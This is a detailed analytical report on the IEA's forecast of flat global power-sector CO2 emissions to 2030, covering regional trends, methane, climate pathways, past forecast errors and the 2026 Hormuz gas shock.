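The emissions intensity of China's electricity is forecast to fall by 4.8% a year, which slightly more than offsets the growth in electricity use, so emissions fall by 0.2% a year. China's power plants emit roughly 5,600 Mt a year, about 40% of the world total. If their emissions rose by 1% a year instead, they would be about 340 Mt higher in 2030 than forecast, enough to turn the forecast decline in world emissions into a rise.

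In India, each additional kilowatt-hour generated between 2025 and 2030 adds about 260 grams of CO2 on average, because solar supplies so much of the growth. In Southeast Asia, which relies mostly on coal and gas, it adds about 530 grams. By 2030, Southeast Asia's electricity has a higher carbon intensity than India's.

Emissions grow by about 180 Mt in India and by 200 Mt or more in Southeast Asia. Since Asia Pacific adds only 149 Mt in total and China's emissions barely change, emissions in the region's other countries must fall by roughly 200 Mt. Korea and Australia, where coal is in decline, probably account for much of that fall. The world total therefore also depends on cuts in the richer parts of Asia Pacific, which the regional table does not show separately.

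### Why the Middle East's emissions stay level

Generation in the Middle East grows by 14%, but emissions rise by only 2 Mt, because renewables supply over half of the growth and gas replaces oil.

The annex figures imply that the region's gas plants emit about 510 g/kWh and its oil plants about 760 g/kWh. Replacing 203 TWh of oil-fired output with gas therefore saves about 51 Mt. Gas output grows by a further 104 TWh to meet new demand, which adds about 53 Mt and roughly offsets the saving.

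If Saudi gas projects ran late and 100 TWh of electricity still came from oil instead of gas, emissions in 2030 would be about 25 Mt higher.

Higher emissions outside the power sector may also offset part of the saving. Burning the oil for those 203 TWh would release about 154 Mt of CO2 a year. If Gulf producers export the oil instead, somebody else will burn it, though this would not add the full 154 Mt to world emissions because some of the exports would replace oil from other producers.

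### How sensitive the plateau is

The forecast for the Americas depends on coal output falling by 265 TWh, but coal plants in the United States have been closing more slowly than planned. If that output continued, the effect on emissions would depend on what it replaced. The calculations for the Americas use the emission factors implied by the region's annex figures, 940 g/kWh for coal and 410 g/kWh for gas. The world calculations use 950 g/kWh for coal and 450 g/kWh for gas.

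| Change from the forecast | Calculation | Effect on annual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Coal in the Americas stays at its 2025 level and replaces gas | 265 TWh × (940 − 410) g/kWh | +140 Mt |
| Coal in the Americas stays at its 2025 level and replaces renewables or meets extra demand | 265 TWh × 940 g/kWh | +249 Mt |
| World generation grows by one extra percentage point in one year, all from gas | 320 TWh × 450 g/kWh | +144 Mt |
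| World generation grows by one extra percentage point in one year, all from coal | 320 TWh × 950 g/kWh | +304 Mt |

In practice the coal would mostly replace gas, and world emissions would fall by about 100 Mt by 2030 instead of 242 Mt. If the coal replaced renewables, world emissions would be about 7 Mt higher in 2030 than in 2025.

An extra percentage point of growth in one year is well within normal variation, since world generation grew by 4.1% in 2024 and 2.9% in 2025. If gas plants supplied the extra 320 TWh, their emissions would cancel about three years of the forecast decline. Those emissions would continue every year until demand fell back or low-emissions sources caught up.

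If generation grew one percentage point faster in each of the five years and gas met the difference, emissions in 2030 would be about 600 Mt (4%) higher than in 2025, which would be hard to call a plateau.

### Emissions outside the total

The IEA's total appears to cover only the CO2 from burning fuel in power plants. The agency publishes upstream emissions, from producing and transporting the fuel, in a separate database of life-cycle factors (IEA, 2026).

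The largest omission is probably methane, which is the main component of natural gas and also escapes from coal mines. It stays in the atmosphere for only about 12 years, but a tonne of it causes about 80 times as much warming as a tonne of CO2 over 20 years and about 30 times as much over a century.

Coal supply and use released 43 Mt of methane in 2025 and natural gas 36 Mt, according to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. These figures cover all uses of the fuels. Power plants burn roughly two thirds of the world's coal and perhaps 40% of its gas, which would make them responsible for about 43 Mt of the combined total. That is equivalent to around 1,300 Mt of CO2 over a century, or 9% of the power sector's CO2 emissions, and around 3,400 Mt over 20 years, or 25%.

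Methane affects the level of emissions much more than it affects the forecast trend. If leakage rates stayed the same, burning less coal and more gas would raise the power sector's methane emissions by about 0.7 Mt by 2030. Counting that methane by its warming effect over 100 years would shrink the forecast decline in emissions from 242 Mt to about 220 Mt.

Methane leakage at average rates does not cancel gas's emissions advantage over coal either. Counting methane's warming effect over 20 years raises gas power's emissions from 450 to about 620 g/kWh and coal power's from 950 to about 1,160. But leakage varies greatly between producers, so gas from a badly run field could have much higher emissions than average.

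The methane estimates are also far less certain than those for CO2. For China's coal sector alone, the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* gives 22 Mt, while one satellite-based analysis estimates about 14 Mt. Hydropower reservoirs worldwide may release another 14 Mt of methane a year, which the tracker does not yet include.

Fulghum and colleagues find a similar trend for 2025 with a broader count, which includes methane and other greenhouse gases, measured in CO2 equivalent, and the life-cycle emissions of bioenergy. They estimate that power-sector emissions fell by only 6 Mt in 2025, after rising by 237 Mt in 2024.

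### A break with the past

Power-sector emissions rose by 13% over the past decade. The IEA expects electricity demand to grow faster through 2030 than it did in that decade, but it does not expect global emissions from power generation to rise.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Fulghum and colleagues found that 2025 was only the fifth year this century in which fossil generation did not rise. The earlier four were years of global recession or exceptionally mild weather, but in 2025 the world economy grew at about its normal rate. One year is limited evidence, especially since good rains in India helped, but solar output grew far too much that year for luck to explain it.

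Emissions in other sectors can also fall while the power sector's stay flat, because some of the new electricity replaces petrol, heating oil and gas. An electric car that uses 18 kWh per 100 kilometres causes about 78 grams of CO2 per kilometre at the average carbon intensity of the world's electricity in 2025, compared with about 160 grams for a typical petrol car. The power sector's total includes the 78 grams but not the petrol emissions avoided. If all the car's electricity came from a coal plant, it would cause about 170 grams per kilometre, slightly more than the petrol car.

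### What climate pathways require

CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, so steady emissions keep warming the planet. On the IEA's forecast, power plants will emit about 69 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2026 to 2030. At the usual central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, those emissions would add about 0.03°C.

In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, emissions from the whole energy system stay near their 2024 level of 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050, and the world warms by nearly 3°C by 2100, according to Argus Media. In the Stated Policies Scenario, warming is about 2.5°C. A power-sector plateau to 2030 doesn't make either outcome inevitable, but one lasting decades would make it very hard to limit warming to 2°C.

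The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario requires a much faster change. Evans reports that even in this scenario, warming peaks above 1.6°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The return relies on removing CO2 from the air with technologies unproven at large scale. According to REGlobal's *global energy outlook 2026 report*, the American research institute Resources for the Future considers the 1.5°C goal no longer plausible and 2°C extremely challenging.

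If power-sector emissions fell in a straight line from 2025 to zero in 2050, they would drop by about 555 Mt a year and reach 11,100 Mt in 2030, a cut of 20%. The IEA forecasts less than a tenth of that reduction. This rough benchmark is probably too lenient for the power sector, because wind, solar and nuclear power can already replace many fossil plants, while cement works and aircraft have fewer alternatives. A straight line to zero in 2045 would require a 25% cut by 2030.

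To follow even the slower line with the same growth in electricity use, CO2 intensity would have to fall by about 7.5% a year, twice the forecast rate. Low-emissions sources would need to replace roughly another 2,700 TWh of coal power by 2030, about a quarter of forecast coal output, so their output would have to grow by nearly 1,700 TWh a year instead of the forecast 1,150.

Total emissions over the five years are less than 8 billion tonnes of CO2 higher in the forecast than on a straight-line decline to zero in 2050, a difference that by itself would change the temperature very little. The delay matters more after 2030, because emissions would then have to fall from 13,644 Mt by about 680 Mt every year to reach zero by 2050. That annual cut is nearly three times the total fall the IEA expects over the whole period to 2030.

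## Testing the forecast: earlier editions and the 2026 gas shock

*Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, forecast that power-sector emissions would start falling that year, but they rose by 1.4%. *Electricity 2026* forecasts a plateau instead. The 2024 edition also expected low-emissions sources to supply almost half of the world's electricity by 2026, a share that *Electricity 2026* expects them to reach in 2030.

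### How earlier forecasts turned out

The January 2024 forecasts in the table come from *Electricity 2024*, and the July 2025 forecasts come from that year's mid-year update. Evans reported the update's wind and solar figures at the time. The wind and solar outcomes come from Ember's data.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions fall in 2024 | January 2024 | Rose by 1.4% |
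| Low-emissions sources supply almost half of generation by 2026 | January 2024 | 42% in 2025, probably about 44% in 2026 |
| Wind and solar meet over 90% of demand growth to 2026 | July 2025 | About 99% in 2025 |
| Wind and solar pass 6,000 TWh by 2026 | July 2025 | About 5,490 TWh in 2025, so very likely |
| Emissions fall slightly in 2026 | July 2025 | The IEA now expects a 1% rise |

If "almost half" means 48%, low-emissions sources will fall short of the forecast by about 1,400 TWh in 2026, which is more than renewables would add in a year and a half at their 2025 pace.

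The July 2025 forecasts for wind and solar have held up well. Forecasts for emissions have done poorly. Emissions are harder to forecast because fossil plants supply whatever demand is left after renewables and nuclear. If demand is 1% higher than expected and coal plants supply the difference, emissions will be about 2% higher than expected, even if the forecast for renewables is right. Strong demand during the heatwaves of 2024 probably explains much of the error in that year's emissions forecast.

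Both emissions forecasts in the table were too low. Two forecasts are a small sample, and nobody could have predicted the gas shock that caused part of the second miss. India also burned much less coal in 2025 than the IEA had expected, so the errors don't all run in one direction. But the second miss was more than one percentage point in a single year, which is large compared with the 1.7% decline that *Electricity 2026* forecasts over five years. This record gives little confidence that emissions in 2030 will be slightly below the 2025 level rather than slightly above it.

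### The moving date for renewables to pass coal

*Electricity 2024* expected renewables to overtake coal in early 2025, and the next edition, published in February 2025, also forecast 2025. By July 2025 the IEA was saying "by 2026 at the latest". In October its annual renewables report gave a range from the end of 2025 to mid-2026, depending on hydropower, according to Argus Media. Both 2026 electricity forecasts put the crossover in 2026.

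The forecast date therefore slipped by about a year over two years. This looks like a modest error given the near tie in 2025, and by Ember's count the forecasts that gave 2025 were right. The date depends too much on how each organisation counts coal to be a good test of the IEA's forecasting.

### Is the solar forecast too low?

The IEA has a long record of underestimating solar power. In the 2010s, successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* showed annual installations levelling off soon after publication. Installations kept rising, and the next edition would start from the higher level and again show them levelling off. The IEA does not present these scenarios as forecasts, but they were repeatedly too low.

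The forecast in *Electricity 2026* is similar. Solar growth in 2025 was over a third larger than in 2024, but the IEA expects the annual increase to stay at roughly its 2025 level until 2030. Because the total keeps rising, percentage growth falls from about 30% in 2025 to an average of 16% a year.

The table compares that forecast, with 610 TWh added every year, to a case in which the amount added rises by 10% a year. Both start from about 2,700 TWh in 2025, which fits the February report's share of around 8%.

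| Year | Forecast: added (TWh) | Forecast: output (TWh) | Forecast: growth | Faster case: added (TWh) | Faster case: output (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 610 | 3,310 | 23% | 682 | 3,382 |
| 2027 | 610 | 3,920 | 18% | 750 | 4,132 |
| 2028 | 610 | 4,530 | 16% | 825 | 4,957 |
| 2029 | 610 | 5,140 | 13% | 908 | 5,865 |
| 2030 | 610 | 5,750 | 12% | 999 | 6,864 |

In the faster case, solar generates about 1,100 TWh more in 2030, over twice the forecast fall in coal output. If all the extra solar replaced coal, coal output would fall by about 15% from 2025 to 2030 instead of 4%, and power-sector emissions by about 9% instead of 1.7%. The real effect would be smaller, because some would replace gas and grid operators would curtail some. Still, no other plausible error in the supply forecast would lower emissions as much.

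The faster case is close to what the IEA once projected. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, found that the *World Energy Outlook 2024* projected solar output to quadruple by 2030 and overtake coal by 2033. The IEA's figures imply solar output of about 1,630 TWh in 2023. If that was the starting point, quadrupling would take it to around 6,500 TWh, about 800 TWh more than in *Electricity 2026*.

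The IEA has since become more cautious. In October 2025 it cut its forecast of renewable capacity additions from 2025 to 2030 by 248 GW, mostly because of policy changes in the United States and China. Its announcement of that forecast, *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, also warned about supply chains and the difficulty of connecting so much solar to the grid. RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that wind and solar will probably need sustained policy support to keep growing as fast as they have.

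The IEA reports that renewable additions still rose by 16% in 2025, to 800 GW, despite grid delays and policy changes. Solar accounted for 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). At the start of 2026, one could reasonably have thought that the IEA was repeating its old mistake.

### The 2026 slowdown in construction

The case for faster growth has weakened since then. The IEA's *Renewables 2026*, published in November, forecasts that renewable additions will fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW, according to *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026). That would make 2026 the first year in more than two decades without a new record, although the total would still be the second-highest ever.

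China accounts for most of the drop. Its solar additions from January to September were almost 55% lower than a year earlier, although this overstates the underlying decline because developers had rushed to build before the switch to auctions in June 2025.

The 11% fall implies about 90 GW less new capacity than in 2025. If all of that is solar, and a gigawatt of panels generates about 1 TWh a year, solar output would be about 90 TWh lower over a full year. Roughly half of that reduction would appear in 2026 and the rest in 2027. In July the IEA forecast that solar generation would grow by about 600 TWh in each of those years. It published the lower construction figure afterwards, so the forecast may now be somewhat high.

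If solar adds 600 TWh in both 2026 and 2027, it would have to add nearly 1,000 TWh in each of the next three years to reach the faster case's 2030 output. That seems unlikely, because the annual increase would have to jump by almost two thirds in 2028, and the new outlook contains no comparable jump. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that *Renewables 2026* expects 3,600 GW of new solar over six years, an average of 600 GW a year. The previous edition expected 3,546 GW from 2025 to 2030, or 591 GW a year, according to *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* (PV Tech, 2025). The IEA's forecast for annual solar construction has therefore barely changed, and both averages are close to what the world built in 2025.

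Even the February forecast will hold only if China's wind and solar additions recover. The government's new target of at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030 requires only about 190 GW a year. The IEA expects China to beat that target by almost 30%, which would take around 350 GW a year. The forecast in *Electricity 2026* that Chinese coal-fired output will stay on its plateau depends on about that pace. If China built only enough to meet its target, its coal plants would probably have to generate more.

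Kizhakedath gives the cut to the forecast for China as both 13% and nearly 116 GW. The two figures cannot refer to the same total, because the IEA expects China to add about 2,520 GW by 2031 and 116 GW is less than 5% of that. The forecast clearly fell, but these figures don't establish by how much.

If the IEA is underestimating solar in 2030, the error is more likely to be in markets such as Africa and the rest of Asia than in China. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that imports of solar panels and batteries into Africa and Asia rose rapidly in 2026. Weak sales in China also leave manufacturers with more panels to export cheaply. As in Pakistan, many of these panels will go on roofs, where they are slow to appear in official statistics.

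### War, the strait and dearer gas

The gas shock began within weeks of the February report. War in the Middle East cut off the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route for LNG from Qatar, one of the world's largest exporters. By late March the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, was calling the disruption the worst energy shock on record (Angelo, 2026, *The Iran oil crisis is the worst energy shock ever recorded*).

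Oil producers can send some of their exports overland by pipeline, but LNG exporters cannot, because their liquefaction plants are on the Gulf coast and load directly onto ships. The IEA says the world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its LNG supply, which drove gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest levels since the 2022–23 crisis.

World LNG trade is a little over 400 million tonnes a year. A fifth of that, burned in power plants that are 50% efficient, could generate about 600 TWh. The effect on electricity was much smaller because the loss did not last the whole year at full scale and exporters elsewhere shipped more, especially from new export plants in North America. In addition, much LNG goes to factories and heating systems, and most of the world's gas-fired power plants burn gas that never travels by ship.

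Higher gas prices then led utilities in several Asian and European countries to burn more coal. In the earlier illustration, LNG matched coal on fuel cost at about $5.50 per million British thermal units. European plants also pay for their CO2 emissions, which raises their break-even LNG price to around $12 at 2025 allowance prices.

European utilities switch to coal only when gas becomes very expensive, as it did in 2026. In much of Asia, coal was cheaper than LNG even before the crisis, so utilities there were generally running their cheapest coal plants as much as they could. How much more coal they burned probably depended on how many plants stood idle and on whether governments relaxed limits on running them.

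### Who paid more and who went without

Average wholesale electricity prices in the EU and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Gas supplies only about a sixth of the EU's electricity, but the most expensive plant needed in a given hour usually sets the wholesale price for all plants, and that plant often runs on gas.

American wholesale prices hardly changed. The United States produces its own gas, moves it by pipeline and exports some as LNG. Foreign buyers were willing to pay far more than American power companies, but export plants can liquefy only a fixed amount of gas. Once they run at full capacity, a higher price abroad cannot increase exports. This protection weakens as companies open new export plants, so the next shock could raise American prices more.

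In India, prices rose by less than 10%, because the country generates little electricity from LNG. Australian prices fell by about 45%, as wind, solar and new batteries reduced the need for gas plants in the evening. Australia exports LNG, so some of its gas plants faced higher fuel costs, but they set the electricity price in fewer hours.

Pakistan and Bangladesh rely heavily on imported LNG and had to save fuel by cutting electricity use. When cargoes under their long-term contracts with Qatar stopped, they had to look for replacements on the open market, where European and Japanese buyers could pay more. Their governments also keep many electricity prices below the cost of supply, so every expensive cargo adds to public debt. Pakistan's rooftop solar panels provided some relief, mostly in the daytime.

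Lower consumption in the two countries reduces emissions slightly, but much of the drop is demand that suppliers could not meet. That consumption may return as soon as gas becomes affordable.

### The July forecast against the February one

The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) revises the February forecasts for 2026 and 2027 but does not extend to 2030. The February column below gives average annual changes over five years, so the update's figure for a single year can differ from that average without being a revision.

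| | February: average, 2026–2030 | July: 2026 | July: 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | +3.6% | +3.6% | +3.8% |
| Renewables | +8.4% | more than +8% | share of generation reaches 37% |
| Solar | just over +600 TWh | about +600 TWh | similar |
| Gas | +2.6% | flat | rebound |
| Nuclear | +2.8% | slower growth than in 2025 | more than +4% |
| Coal | −0.9% | rise | decline |
| Emissions | −0.4% | +1% | flat |

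The shock hardly changed the outlook for renewables. If renewable and total generation grew at the average rates forecast in February, renewables would supply about 37% of electricity in 2027, the same share as in the July forecast. Renewables are also still forecast to pass coal in 2026.

The July update gives no figure for the increase in coal output, but the emissions forecast allows an estimate. A 1% rise in emissions is about 140 Mt. With gas output flat, that corresponds to roughly 150 TWh of extra coal power, an increase of 1.4%. At the average rate in the February forecast, coal output would have fallen by about 95 TWh, so the difference is around 245 TWh. Gas falls short of its February average by about 180 TWh and nuclear by about 50 TWh, which explains nearly all of the difference.

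Fuel switching therefore explains a large part of the revision, but the IEA says that weather also raised coal-fired and oil-fired output in the first half of the year. Later data suggest that weather mattered even more. After the weak monsoon, India's coal plants are on course to generate roughly 95 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, almost two thirds of the estimated worldwide increase. India uses so little gas for electricity that the Hormuz gas shock can explain very little of India's increase.

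In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), its announcement of the July update, the IEA expects growth in renewables and nuclear to stop emissions from rising further in 2027. Emissions could then still reach the February figure for 2030, but only by falling about 0.9% a year from 2028 to 2030. Gas output would have to grow by 3.2% a year from 2027 instead of 2.6% from 2026.

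The gas rebound in 2027 depends on LNG shipments recovering, and Evans still described the Hormuz crisis as ongoing in early December. A second year without growth in gas output now looks quite possible. That would probably raise coal use and emissions above the July forecast, unless high prices also slowed demand growth.

### El Niño and hydropower

El Niño sharply cut India's hydropower in the second half of 2026. The July update warned that El Niño could also reduce hydropower and wind output in Latin America and Southeast Asia. The worldwide effect will not be clear until countries publish annual figures, and heavy rain in some regions could offset drought in others.

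Hydropower generates roughly 4,400 TWh a year worldwide, so a 3% fall would remove about 130 TWh. If coal plants replaced all of it, emissions would rise by about 125 Mt, nearly as much as the increase that the IEA forecast for 2026.

Even that would probably not stop renewables from passing coal. Growth of 8% adds about 860 TWh. If hydropower lost 130 TWh and wind and solar in China fell 190 TWh short of the pace in the February forecast, and the 8% accounted for neither, renewables would still reach about 11,270 TWh. Coal would be at about 10,910 TWh with the increase estimated above, or 11,040 TWh if it also replaced the lost hydropower.

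### The outlook after the shock

The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, contains no new forecast to compare with *Electricity 2026*. Evans reports that its main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite the crisis. The *Outlook* suggests that the world's CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. A 2025 peak is compatible with a 1% rise in power-sector emissions in 2026 if all other emissions fall by about 0.6%, which expensive oil makes plausible.

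The IEA added a case in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis and oil and gas use declines faster. Xinhua reports that 25 countries have already announced policies to promote electrification since February 2026. The effect on power-sector emissions is uncertain, because electric cars and heat pumps reduce oil and gas use but increase electricity demand.

Delgado and Arasu (2026) write in *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'* that the crisis has also strengthened the argument for keeping coal plants as a backup, especially in Asian countries with their own coal. Backup plants don't have to run often, but the forecast for coal relies on closures in some countries, and governments that have just been through a fuel shortage will probably be slower to approve them.

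Importing countries can respond to the gas shock by installing solar panels and batteries within months, and owners can run existing coal plants harder almost at once. New reactors ordered in response will not be ready before 2030, and the shortage of turbines limits how much capacity new gas plants can add by then.
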